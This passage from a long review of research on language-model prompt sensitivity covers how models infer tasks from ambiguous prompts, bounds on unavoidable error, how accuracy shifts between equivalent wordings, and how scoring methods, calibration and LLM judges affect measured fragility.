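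An ideal reasoner would have ruled out the country task from the first pair, regardless of the second, because Apple is not a country. The model's error shows that it combines evidence more loosely than Bayes' rule prescribes, perhaps because one strong association outweighs an earlier contradiction.

Some failures involve no rival task. The model sometimes completed "Bluesmobile" with "The Blues Brothers", the name of the film. Yang and colleagues attribute such answers to free association, which determines the answer when the signal for the intended task is too weak.

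They found a similar conflict with lists of numbers. In the clear version, the examples were [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, so the rule was to pick the even number. The model got 94% right. In the ambiguous version, the second list was [4, 3], so both examples also fitted the rule "pick the first number". The model's accuracy at picking the even number fell to 0%. This was hardly a failure, because the examples gave no reason to prefer even numbers. When two tasks fit the examples equally well, the model's choice depends on its prior, and this model evidently had a strong prior for picking the first number.

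The heads are weaker evidence in that experiment because those that supposedly named the even-number task favored words such as "pair", "two" and "duo", which don't clearly describe evenness.

More generally, the method finds only those parts of a model whose output translates into words, and the researchers decide which words count. When three other language models wrote the word lists, the method found similar sets of heads, so the choice of words was not arbitrary. But a head can qualify even if its output translates into a word for the task in only one prompt out of ten. Earlier researchers found a different set of heads that trigger a task without producing words for it, and the two sets hardly overlap in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

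All 17 tasks have short, simple names, and none of the tasks is NLI. The study also doesn't explain how the words of a prompt lead to the activity of these heads. So we don't know whether T0++ had a strong internal signal for NLI when the prompt asked about grammar, although the experiment suggests what to look for.

### When the prompt contains too little information

Even a more skilled model can't tell which task each user wants if users with different intentions write exactly the same prompt. Suppose 57% of the people who write a certain prompt want NLI and 43% want sentiment, and the two tasks require opposite answers. A model that knows these proportions can do no better than always choosing NLI, which will be wrong for 43% of users.

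In *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) turn this observation into a theorem. In their example, a patient's pain has a true severity $\theta$ between 0 and 1, but the patient reports it only as a whole number from 1 to 10. A language model must then recommend a treatment strength. Each severity counts as a separate task. Severities of 0.52 and 0.58 call for slightly different treatments, but the patient reports 6 for both.

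The ideal prediction is a bell curve centered on $\theta$, with a variance of $\sigma^2$ for biological uncertainty. The model's prediction is a curve of the same width centered on some value $\mu$. Mguni and colleagues measure the loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For these two curves it is

$$\frac{(\theta-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

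After a report of 6, the true severity lies somewhere between 0.5 and 0.6. If every value in this range is equally likely, the best choice for $\mu$ is the midpoint, 0.55. The average squared distance from the midpoint of a range of width $\Delta$ is $\Delta^2/12$. With $\Delta = 0.1$, this gives $1/1200$, so the smallest possible average loss is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\times\frac{1}{1200}=\frac{1}{2400\,\sigma^2}.$$

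More training data or medical knowledge can't lower this loss, because the report doesn't distinguish 0.52 from 0.58. But the loss may be small. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, the loss is about 0.04, and the typical error in severity is about 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1. Reporting severity in 100 steps would make the loss 100 times smaller.

The general theorem is about $K$ tasks that are equally likely within a group, where the group as a whole has probability $\alpha$. It requires the tasks to be truly different. For any internal version of the prompt, the model's average loss over any two of the tasks must be at least $\delta$. The last assumption is that the version of the prompt that reaches the model's problem-solving part contains at most $B$ units of information about which task the user wants. The expected loss is then at least

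$$\alpha\,\delta\left[1-\frac{B+\log 2}{\log K}\right]_+,$$

where the plus sign means that a negative value counts as zero.

Because any two tasks conflict, at most one task can have a loss below $\delta$ for a given internal version of the prompt. If the user wanted a different task, the loss is at least $\delta$. When the prompt carries limited information, Fano's inequality from information theory gives a minimum for how often this happens.

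Identifying one of 16 tasks takes four bits, since four yes/no questions are enough. If the prompt provides only one bit, the bracket is $1-(1+1)/4 = 1/2$, so the loss is at least half of $\alpha\delta$. If the prompt provides three bits or more, the formula gives a lower bound of zero, so it doesn't guarantee any error. With two tasks the bound is always zero, so only the direct argument about identical prompts applies to the choice between NLI and sentiment.

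Mguni and colleagues conclude that language models can't be universal problem solvers through prompting alone. They are right in the sense that any system with a limited channel will fail on some groups of tasks, but their theorem gives no estimate of how much information real prompts carry. In ordinary cases, a short phrase is enough to pick one of 16 tasks. When a prompt carries too little information, it is usually because the user left the phrase out, or because software shortened or rewrote the prompt before the model used it.

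Mguni and colleagues suggest remedies that follow from the formula. A user can give more detail or add an image, a system can preserve more of the original meaning when it rewrites a prompt, and a model can ask a question before it answers. A longer prompt doesn't help if the added text contains nothing about the task. The same limit applies to researchers who test models with prompts so sparse that several tasks fit them equally well.

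An error is unavoidable only if the prompt lacked the information needed to infer the task. One way to check is to give the same prompt to another model. Claude Opus 5.5 usually found a suitable method for Zhang and Coston's unguided child-welfare request, so the prompt contained enough information for a model to guess correctly, and the models that predicted the wrong quantity failed to use it.

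## How far accuracy moves between wordings that mean the same

*Prompt sensitivity* is how much a model's answers or accuracy change between prompts that mean the same thing. Testers measure it by giving one model several such prompts and comparing its answers. If a model is very sensitive, its test score depends partly on the prompt the tester happened to write.

### Measures that can disagree

Suppose a model answers four questions under two wordings, A and B:

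| Question | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right |
| 2 | right | wrong |
| 3 | wrong | right |
| 4 | wrong | wrong |

Accuracy is 50% with both wordings, so the *spread*, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst prompt, is zero. The *standard deviation across prompts*, which measures how far the accuracies typically lie from their average, is also zero. But the results differ on questions 2 and 3, so the *share of answers that change* is 50%. The wording therefore matters to someone who needs the answer to question 2, even though it doesn't change the average score.

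The spread has another weakness. Because it uses only the two extremes, it can grow but never shrink as a researcher tries more prompts.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measure sensitivity by splitting a variance. They score each answer $Y$ as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and write

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}.$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance between the questions' average scores, so it measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variance between prompts for the same question, averaged over the questions. In the example, the four questions have average scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which gives a $V_{\text{item}}$ of 0.125. Questions 2 and 3 each have a variance of 0.25 between prompts and the others have none, so $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is also 0.125, and wording accounts for half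 of the total variance.

Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounts for up to half of the variance in real models too. This is a share of the variance, not of the score, so it can be large even when few answers change. Suppose a model gets 98 of 100 questions right under both of two wordings, and under each wording it also gets a different one of the remaining two right. Accuracy is 99% both times and only two answers change, yet $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is about half of the total variance because almost nothing else varies. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, so their figure includes any random variation in the model's answers.

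A measure can also vary widely between wordings when the model can't do the task. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), small models had to approve cases or send them for review. The false-approval rate of Qwen3-0.6B was 1.2% with one wording and 100% with two others. It sent almost every case for review with the first wording and approved every case with one of the others. Its accuracy, averaged over good and bad cases, stayed near the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording had changed its default answer but not its ability to tell the two apart.

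### The early measurements

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews the first large studies. Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied only formatting details such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) paraphrased the instructions and evaluated more than 6.5 million instances across 20 models and 39 tasks. The choice of paraphrase changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

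These studies each varied one aspect of the prompt. DOVE, a dataset that Habba and colleagues published in 2025, varies several at once, including the instruction's wording, the separators, the labels of the answer options and the solved examples. This matters because a separator may lower accuracy only with some instructions.

The most striking figures from this period compare the best and worst prompts. Cao and colleagues (2024) found a 45-point gap between the two for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored only 9.4% with the worst prompt. Such extremes show how badly a model can do with an unlucky choice of prompt, but not what a typical user should expect. Sparse prompts and the scoring method may account for part of these gaps.

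### Phrasings that suit some examples and not others

Sadrieh tested whether always using the best phrasing could remedy sensitivity, as it would if only a few bad phrasings were responsible. Sadrieh trained two Llama and two Qwen models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions on 48 datasets, then tested them on 11 others, each with 5 to 15 templates written by people. Sadrieh removed templates that nobody could answer without further context, because they would have inflated the apparent sensitivity. Sadrieh also removed templates that turned a dataset into a different task, because they could have brought tasks from the training data into the test.

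The main measure compares two gaps. One is the ordinary spread on a dataset. The other is the gap between the best and worst template for each single example, averaged over all examples. The *interaction fraction* is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{spread on the whole dataset}}{\text{average gap per example}}.$$

In the four-question example, the spread is 0 and the average gap is 0.5, so the fraction is 100%. If wording A had instead got questions 1, 2 and 3 right and wording B only question 1, the spread and the average gap would both be 0.5, and the fraction would be 0%. Using A throughout would then get as many questions right as picking the better wording for each question.

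These are some of the results, in percent:

| Test dataset | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 0.6 billion | Qwen, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC (does a word have the same sense in two sentences?) | 80 | 78 | 93 | 51 |
| RTE (two-label inference) | 65 | 70 | 63 | 55 |
| COPA (choosing a cause or effect) | 72 | 37 | 80 | 26 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 21 | 7 | 18 | 15 |
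| Average of all 11 | 57 | 53 | 66 | 41 |

Averaging over the four models, Sadrieh attributes 54% of the variability per example to the interaction between a phrasing and a particular example. This figure is a ratio of gaps, not a share of variance. Comparing the best and worst templates on a whole dataset therefore misses more than half of the movement that a user with one question might see. HellaSwag is the exception because a few of its templates work badly for almost every example.

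A high fraction can come from guessing rather than from certain phrasings suiting certain examples. A model that guesses would be right under some templates and wrong under others at random, which pushes the fraction towards 100%. Guessing may partly explain the smallest Qwen model's 93% on WiC.

Good phrasings don't transfer well between models either. Sadrieh looked for the best single template to train each of the two smallest models on, and the two models had the same best template on only about 30% of the datasets.

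### Training a model on several phrasings

A developer can try to remove this sensitivity to wording by training on several phrasings of every example. For each phrasing, training computes an update, a small change to the model's parameters that would make the right answer more probable. Ordinary training averages these updates.

Updates from different phrasings of the same examples often conflict. In the smallest Llama model, at least two phrasings pushed 57% of the parameters in opposite directions, and averaging the updates reduced their size by about a fifth. The conflict was strongest in the early layers. Sadrieh suggests that these layers depend more on the prompt's surface form, while later layers work with something more abstract.

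The 57% is well below what chance would produce. If five phrasings each pushed a parameter up or down at random, at least two would disagree 94% of the time. The updates also pointed in fairly similar directions overall, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

Sadrieh's first method, Prompt-TIES, combines the updates in three steps:

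1. Set the smallest 20% of the pushes from each phrasing to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining pushes to see whether up or down is stronger.
3. Average only the pushes in the stronger direction.

Suppose three phrasings change a parameter by +0.6, +0.4 and −0.4, and the first step keeps all three changes. Their ordinary average is +0.2. Prompt-TIES drops the −0.4 and averages the other two, which gives +0.5. The other method, Prompt-DARE, differs only in the first step, where it removes a random 20% of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate.

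On the two smallest models, both methods roughly halved the variance between phrasings. Sadrieh calculated this variance only for examples that a model could solve under at least one phrasing, since a model that is always wrong is consistent but not useful. The methods lowered the small Llama model's average score but gave the small Qwen model its best scores and most consistent answers.

The advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA, a technique that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. The gap between the best and worst template on a whole dataset hardly narrowed. The methods also need memory to hold a separate update from each phrasing. A more consistent model can also give the same wrong answer to every phrasing. Sadrieh examined six COPA examples on which an ordinarily trained model had split its answers. Prompt-TIES gave the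 same answer under every template for four of them, including one on which it was always wrong.

Mixing all phrasings at random during training gave the highest average score on three of the four models but did not make answers more consistent. Two more elaborate methods, which reward a model for treating phrasings alike, rarely did better on new tasks. Across all methods, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 34% to 57% of the average score, depending on the model.

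### Which changes do the most harm

Romanou and colleagues changed the questions in six multiple-choice tests in four ways. They introduced typing and spacing errors, padded the start and end of the prompt with extra characters, added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. The table shows how many points accuracy fell with the worst variant of each kind, averaged over the six tests:

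| Model | Typing and spacing | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing did little harm to the accuracy of any of these models except GPT-5. For the smallest Llama model, accuracy on the worst paraphrase was on average no lower than on the original. Romanou and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model's paraphrase uses more standard language, which makes the question easier. If so, people's own rewordings could have larger effects.

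The columns are also not quite comparable. Each figure comes from the worst variant of its kind, which tends to be worse when there are more variants, and there were only three kinds of paraphrase.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found the same order in much smaller models. Typing errors changed a model's internal state most, followed by errors in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by replacing words with synonyms. They point out that a typing error breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces, while a paraphrase leaves most of the prompt's pieces intact.

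Some rewordings improve results. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, divides paraphrases into types by the linguistic change they make, such as a different word or a different sentence structure. Rewording instructions with models trained on these types improved results by an average of 6.4% in writing titles, 6.3% in summarizing and 6.0% in completing texts. These rewordings were deliberate, so the figures don't measure how much an accidental change in wording would worsen results.

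Rewording a prompt could have serious consequences in medicine, but the evidence there is weaker than it may seem. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three biomedical models on 100 medical exam questions per condition. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% with the original wording to about 96% when the vocabulary was changed and 93–95% when the sentence structure was changed. The study's conclusion calls this a fall in accuracy, but its results table has no accuracy score.

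In one example from the study, the model switched its diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to fluid in the lungs when the sentence structure changed. That is a dangerous error, but a drop of about five points in valid responses doesn't support the claim that models "often break down" under such changes. Some of the substitutions also altered the meaning. The study lists "stethoscope" as a replacement for "auscultation", which means listening to sounds inside the body, so a different answer after that substitution might be reasonable.

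### Why small changes can matter

Liu and Chu explain sensitivity with a standard approximation from calculus. At each layer, a model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers, $h$. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the lists for two prompts with the same meaning, and let $\pi(h)$ be the probability of the right answer. If the lists are close together, then

$$\log \pi(h_1) - \log \pi(h_0) \approx g \cdot (h_1 - h_0),$$

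where $g$ is the gradient, which shows how strongly the log probability responds to a change in each number. The size of the right-hand side can't exceed the length of $g$ times the distance between the lists:

$$|\log \pi(h_1) - \log \pi(h_0)| \lesssim \|g\| \times \|h_1 - h_0\|.$$

If the gradient has length 0.1 and the lists are 5 apart, the limit is 0.5. The probability of the right answer can then change by a factor of up to $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. A right answer with probability 0.40 under one wording could have a probability between 0.24 and 0.66 under the other. A shift that large could change the model's choice if a wrong answer has a similar probability.

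Liu and Chu found that language models move prompts with the same meaning further apart. Image classifiers instead bring pictures of the same kind of object closer together in their middle layers, which is partly how they keep their answers stable. In Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 70 in the last. Forcing the distance to zero at a chosen layer made the model less sensitive to wording, which is good evidence that the distance helps cause the sensitivity.

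The comparison with image classifiers is less convincing. Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's lists to a common length before measuring distances, but the figure of 70 comes from unscaled lists. These usually get longer in later layers, so part of the growth may have nothing to do with wording. A large upper limit also doesn't guarantee a large change, and the approximation is less reliable at large distances. Within each family of models, though, a higher limit went with higher sensitivity on an existing measure. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters.

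### Newer and larger models

A check from October 2026 found no reliable effect of paraphrasing. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, study decisions such as whether to move a healthy dog out of shallow water or rescue an e-book reader from it first. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash reword each of their 285 prompts once, and kept the 262 rewordings that two other models accepted as natural and equivalent. They then compared how often four models put the person or animal first:

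| Model | Original wording (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Change in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7 | 11.7 | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4 | 19.5 | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7 | 15.7 | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6 | 73.0 | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

All the intervals include zero, but the one for Jev is so wide that a drop of 20 points would fit the data. The comparison also averages over prompts, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out, as they did in the four-question example. With only one paraphrase per prompt, it can't measure the gap between a good wording and a bad one. The result agrees with Romanou and colleagues, who found small effects of paraphrasing in most of their models, and doesn't conflict with Sadrieh's finding about single examples.

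Larger models are less sensitive on some measures. In Sadrieh's study, the lowest variance between phrasings was about 0.06 for the small models and below 0.03 for the large ones. The spread on whole datasets fell with size in the Llama family but rose in the Qwen family, though Sadrieh suspects that the larger Qwen model's different training affected its results. Cao and colleagues found that the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly with size in the older Llama 2 family, from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The drop in score from typing errors was only about three points smaller for Claude Opus 4.5 than for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

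Ordinary instruction tuning raises average scores but, according to the studies Sadrieh reviews, leaves most of the sensitivity to wording in place. The survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) suggests that this sensitivity has changed form. GPT-3 depended heavily on carefully chosen examples, while later models may react more to the requested output format, the available tools or how a conversation is divided into turns.

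There is little evidence on leading models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both date from 2025, and Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have made it look more sensitive to wording than it is in normal use. No comparable measurements appear to exist for the strongest models of late 2026 with full reasoning. The evidence for the training methods and the mathematical account comes entirely from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

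### One prompt is one draw

When a researcher tests a model with a single prompt, the score is one of a range that reasonable prompts could have produced. Suppose two models each have accuracies that follow a bell curve across such prompts, with an average of 70% and a standard deviation of 3 points. If each model is tested with its own randomly chosen prompt, their scores will differ by more than 4 points about a third of the time.

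Using the same prompt for both models doesn't fully solve the problem, because a prompt that suits one may not suit the other. Romanou and colleagues found that a single kind of change to the prompts altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. A lead of a point or two on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model is better. The finding doesn't show that weak models often overtook strong ones, since a ranking changes even if only two closely matched models swap places. A fairer comparison tests every model on the same set of prompts and reports the average and the spread.

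The danger is greater when the researcher picks the prompt after seeing the results. In the example, someone who tries ten prompts and reports the best one can expect a score of about 74.6% instead of 70%. If the model is used to measure something, such as how many texts have some property, picking the prompt this way can produce a false finding about the world.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a safeguard in which researchers settle the prompt, settings and analysis on current models, then publish them with a rule for which future models qualify. They then run the study on the first qualifying model to be released. Researchers in other fields often publish their plan of analysis before collecting data, but this gives little protection when anyone can first try the plan on an existing model. For the models in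 their study, the average wait for a qualifying model would have been about two weeks.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, where they took the true number to be zero. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two days, where the true rate was about 50%. They ran 11 configurations on 20 models and counted a result as a false finding if it was at least 3 points above the truth. When a configuration produced a false finding on one model, it usually failed to do so on the next:

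| Test | False findings | Not repeated on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Calories | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| The authors' own preregistered run, both tests | 7 | 6 (86%) |

The configurations also differed in ways other than wording, such as how random the answers were and whether the model judged one item or ten at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, labeled 11% to 13% of the human reviews as AI-written when it judged them in batches of ten, and none when it judged them one at a time.

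Luck can explain much of the calorie result. In 100 coin tosses, 53 or more come up heads about 31% of the time, so a lucky result like that would fail to repeat about 69% of the time, close to the observed 73%. Only two results, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the 59% that Thomas and colleagues give as the threshold for statistical significance with 100 items. The test is therefore weak evidence that particular prompts influence particular models. The safeguard is useful either way, because a fresh run can reveal a lucky result as well as a tuned prompt. The safeguard also detected real effects about as often as repeating the study on the same model did.

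Preregistering a prompt can't remove a bias that successive models share. The prompt with solved examples gave 54% to 58% on the calorie question for four models in a row. A researcher could have preregistered that prompt after the first three models and still confirmed a false finding on the fourth.

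## How much of that movement comes from sparse prompts and from scoring

Some researchers attribute gaps of 45 or even 76 points between equivalent prompts to flaws in the experiments rather than to extreme fragility in the models. If a prompt never states the task, the model has to infer it, and a small change in wording can change what it infers. If a scoring program accepts only certain forms of answer, a change in wording can lead the model to give good answers in a form the program rejects. If these researchers are right, experiments that fix these problems should show much less sensitivity.

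### Prompts that never state the task

Pecher and colleagues tested the part of this claim about prompts. They used ten minimal and ten instructive prompts for each of three datasets: SST2 (the sentiment of film reviews), AG News (news reports on four topics) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions with four options). A minimal prompt for sentiment is the review followed by "All in all, the film was". An instructive prompt adds instructions to determine the sentiment and to use only the labels "negative" and "positive".

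Pecher and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2 (13 billion parameters), Llama-3.1 (8 billion) and Llama-3.2 (3 billion). The base versions have learned only to continue text. The researchers determined every answer in two ways, from the probabilities the model gave the labels and from the text it generated.

The table shows the average accuracy of two base models on sentiment, in percent, with the standard deviation across the ten prompts in brackets:

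| Base model | Probabilities, minimal | Probabilities, instructive | Text, minimal | Text, instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 69.2 (7.3) | 85.4 (4.3) | 4.1 (3.6) | 72.7 (21.3) |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 82.6 (5.1) | 77.6 (11.9) | 1.2 (1.6) | 64.3 (10.4) |

When answers were read from the model's probabilities, instructions helped Llama-3.1 a great deal. On MMLU, they raised its accuracy from 43.6% to 57.0% and cut the standard deviation from 14.4 points to 0.6.

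A few bad prompts caused most of that spread. Pecher and colleagues divided the minimal MMLU prompts by whether the model gave the labels more or less probability than average. The high group averaged 52.7% accuracy and the low group 22.4%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The overall average was 43.6%, so three of the ten prompts must have been in the low group. Exactly three of the ten end right after the answer options, with no lead-in such as "Answer:" or "I think it is", so these may be the three that failed.

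How the answer was read affected accuracy even more than the instructions did. With the same model and the same minimal prompts, accuracy on sentiment was 69.2% when the answer was read from probabilities and 4.1% when it was read from generated text. Accuracy from generated text was far below the 50% expected from guessing because most replies contained no usable label. The models often wrote more about the film instead. Accuracy has little room to vary near zero, so the small standard deviation of 3.6 is not evidence of robustness.

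Instructions raised the text score to 72.7%, but the standard deviation was 21.3 points, so the base model was still very sensitive to their wording. The instructive prompts both state the task and list the labels, and the experiment doesn't show which helped more.

Instructions sometimes made results worse. On sentiment, they lowered Llama-3.2's accuracy, as read from probabilities, and more than doubled its standard deviation. Pecher and colleagues report that on AG News, instructions lowered accuracy by this measure for all the models. Base Llama-3.1 scored 62.9% with instructions and somewhere between 66% and 75% without them. Pecher and colleagues suspect problems with the dataset and the models. A bias against one label may have contributed, because with instructions all six models gave the technology label the lowest average probability of the four.

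The AG News results also cast doubt on part of their explanation, which is that choosing the most probable label is more or less random when all the labels have tiny probabilities. Base Llama-3.1 put only about 0.06% of its probability on the four topic labels with minimal prompts, compared with 32% with instructions, yet it was more accurate with the minimal prompts. The order of the labels can therefore be informative even when their probabilities are very small. Among prompts of the same kind, though, accuracy was consistently higher with those that gave the labels more probability.

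### A failure of format or a different task

Pecher and colleagues used *linear probes* to test whether the models encoded the correct answers they failed to give. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the right label from a model's internal values at one layer. Even with minimal prompts, probes on the middle layers were quite accurate, only slightly less so than with prompts that contained solved examples. Accuracy peaked around layer 20 and then fell to about chance in the last layers. The exception was Llama-2, where accuracy dropped much earlier and stayed around chance on MMLU.

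Pecher and colleagues conclude that the models can solve the task internally but fail when they produce the output. The probes are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a probe learns the task from labelled examples and can succeed even if the model has not solved it. For example, a model that is only continuing a film review also needs to track whether the reviewer liked the film, and a probe would find that information too.

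The fall to chance in the last layers also probably reflects the probes' failure to extract the information. With instructions, base Llama-3.1 reached 85.4% accuracy on sentiment using its word probabilities, which a language model computes from its last layer in an almost linear step. That layer must therefore still have contained the information.

The score of 4.1% comes mainly from unscorable answers, which a model could produce while doing different tasks. If it completes "All in all, the film was" with "a waste of two hours", it has expressed the right sentiment in the wrong form. If it goes on to describe the plot, it has continued the review instead of judging it. The prompt allows both, and Pecher and colleagues don't report how common each was. The models were fairly accurate when choosing between the two labels, which suggests that format was a large part of the problem. This case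 differs from T0++ performing inference when asked about grammar, because here the prompt gave no instruction for the model to ignore.

### Calibration, examples and instruction tuning

A model may lean towards one label whatever the input. *Calibration* measures this lean with a neutral input, such as an empty review, and corrects for it. Let $p_k$ be the probability of label $k$ for a real review and $b_k$ its probability for the empty one. The calibrated probability is

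$$q_k = \frac{p_k / b_k}{\sum_j p_j / b_j}.$$

Suppose a model gives "positive" 75% and "negative" 25% for the empty review, and 60% and 40% for a real review. Without calibration, the answer is "positive". Calibration divides the real review's probabilities by the empty review's, so "positive" gets 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8 and "negative" gets 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 33% and 67%. The answer changes to "negative" because the real review made "positive" less likely than it was with the empty review.

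A lean of this size is realistic. With minimal prompts, base Llama-3.1 gave "positive" three times the probability of "negative" on average, although about half of the reviews are negative. Yet calibration hardly helped, as this table of Llama-3.1's accuracy on sentiment shows. All the figures are for minimal prompts, read from probabilities:

| Remedy | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
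|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2 (7.3) | 84.8 (4.0) |
| Calibration | 70.3 (7.4) | 83.4 (4.4) |
| Two solved examples per class | 75.1 (20.0) | 95.1 (0.4) |
| Both | 75.4 (20.1) | 95.0 (0.4) |

Switching to the instruction-tuned version helped much more than calibration did. Adding examples then removed almost all of the remaining spread, but it made the base version's accuracy vary far more between prompts. It also lowered the accuracy of base Llama-3.2 from 82.6% to 56.6%. Calibration also lowered accuracy for base Llama-3.1 with instructive prompts on AG News, from 62.9% to 54.9%.

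Examples show the form of the answer especially well. With minimal prompts on AG News, they raised the accuracy of base Llama-3.1's generated text from 3.5% to 74.3%. Instructions without examples raised it only to 50.8%.

Pecher and colleagues recommend combining instructive prompts, examples and an instruction-tuned model. Their evidence for adding examples to instructive prompts is weak, because the examples changed almost nothing on the sentiment and news tasks. For base Llama-3.1, the average probability of "negative" was 0.228 both with and without them. Solved examples normally affect a model's probabilities much more than this, so the examples may not have reached the model in those tests. They did have an effect on MMLU, but they raised the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1's accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.4%.

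### Judging answers by their meaning

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested the claim about scoring. They gave seven models 12 templates for each of six tests and compared two kinds of scoring. One was the usual automatic method for each test, such as comparing the probabilities of the options. In the other, a separate language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was given the question and judged whether the tested model's reply matched the correct answer.

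The difference was sometimes very large. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2 with 9 billion parameters ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. It also fell for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 14.1 points to 1.8, so the greater robustness of newer models is not the only reason.

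The templates show how a rigid scoring method can go wrong. One tells the model to reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction starts with "I", so a scorer that compares the options' probabilities as the first word is checking the wrong position. On NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, the usual method counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the answer key has "50 years".

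On multiple-choice tests, the comparison changed more than the scoring method, because the judge read complete replies while the usual method never let the model write one. Part of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model answer in its own way. A language model is not always needed as a judge. On MATH, a mathematics test, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognizes equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

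Models' rankings also became more consistent. A rank correlation of 1 means that two templates put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. These are averages over all pairs of templates for the same four open models:

| Test | Usual method | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

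The judge did not remove all the variation. On GPQA, the ranking of these models still depended a good deal on the template. Hua and colleagues also had three students mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each test. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others, and on GPQA this share was 48%.

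Hua and colleagues take the 73% as evidence that templates have little effect, but that conclusion holds better for average accuracy than for individual answers. Rigid scoring can't explain the changes between templates, because people marked the answers. But one odd answer out of 12 breaks perfect agreement, so two randomly chosen templates would disagree on fewer than 27% of questions.

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of extracting multiple-choice answers with people's reading of the same replies. Traditional methods often underestimated the models' performance. Language models used as extractors also made systematic errors, such as solving the question themselves instead of reporting the option given in the reply. Requiring a strict answer format makes extraction easier, but it can lower accuracy by leaving the model less room to reason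 in words.

A judge can also be sensitive to the wording of its own prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when grading prompts were reworded with very similar meaning, agreement between the resulting judgements ranged from 0.0 to 0.7, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Hua and colleagues got similar results when they used a second judge model on ARC-Challenge, and their main judge agreed closely with the students overall (0.92 on the same kind of scale). The risk is probably smaller when a judge only has to compare a reply with a known answer.

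Evidence from larger models also conflicts with the strongest version of the claim. *ReliableEval* (2025) tested five leading models of the time with many prompts that had the same meaning, and found that even GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were substantially sensitive to wording.

### Codebooks written for people

A prompt can state the task and list the permitted answers without defining those answers. Researchers who employ people to classify texts usually give them a codebook with background, definitions of the categories and worked examples. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, used three codebooks from experimental economics as prompts. They removed material such as greetings and payment details but kept nearly all the relevant wording.

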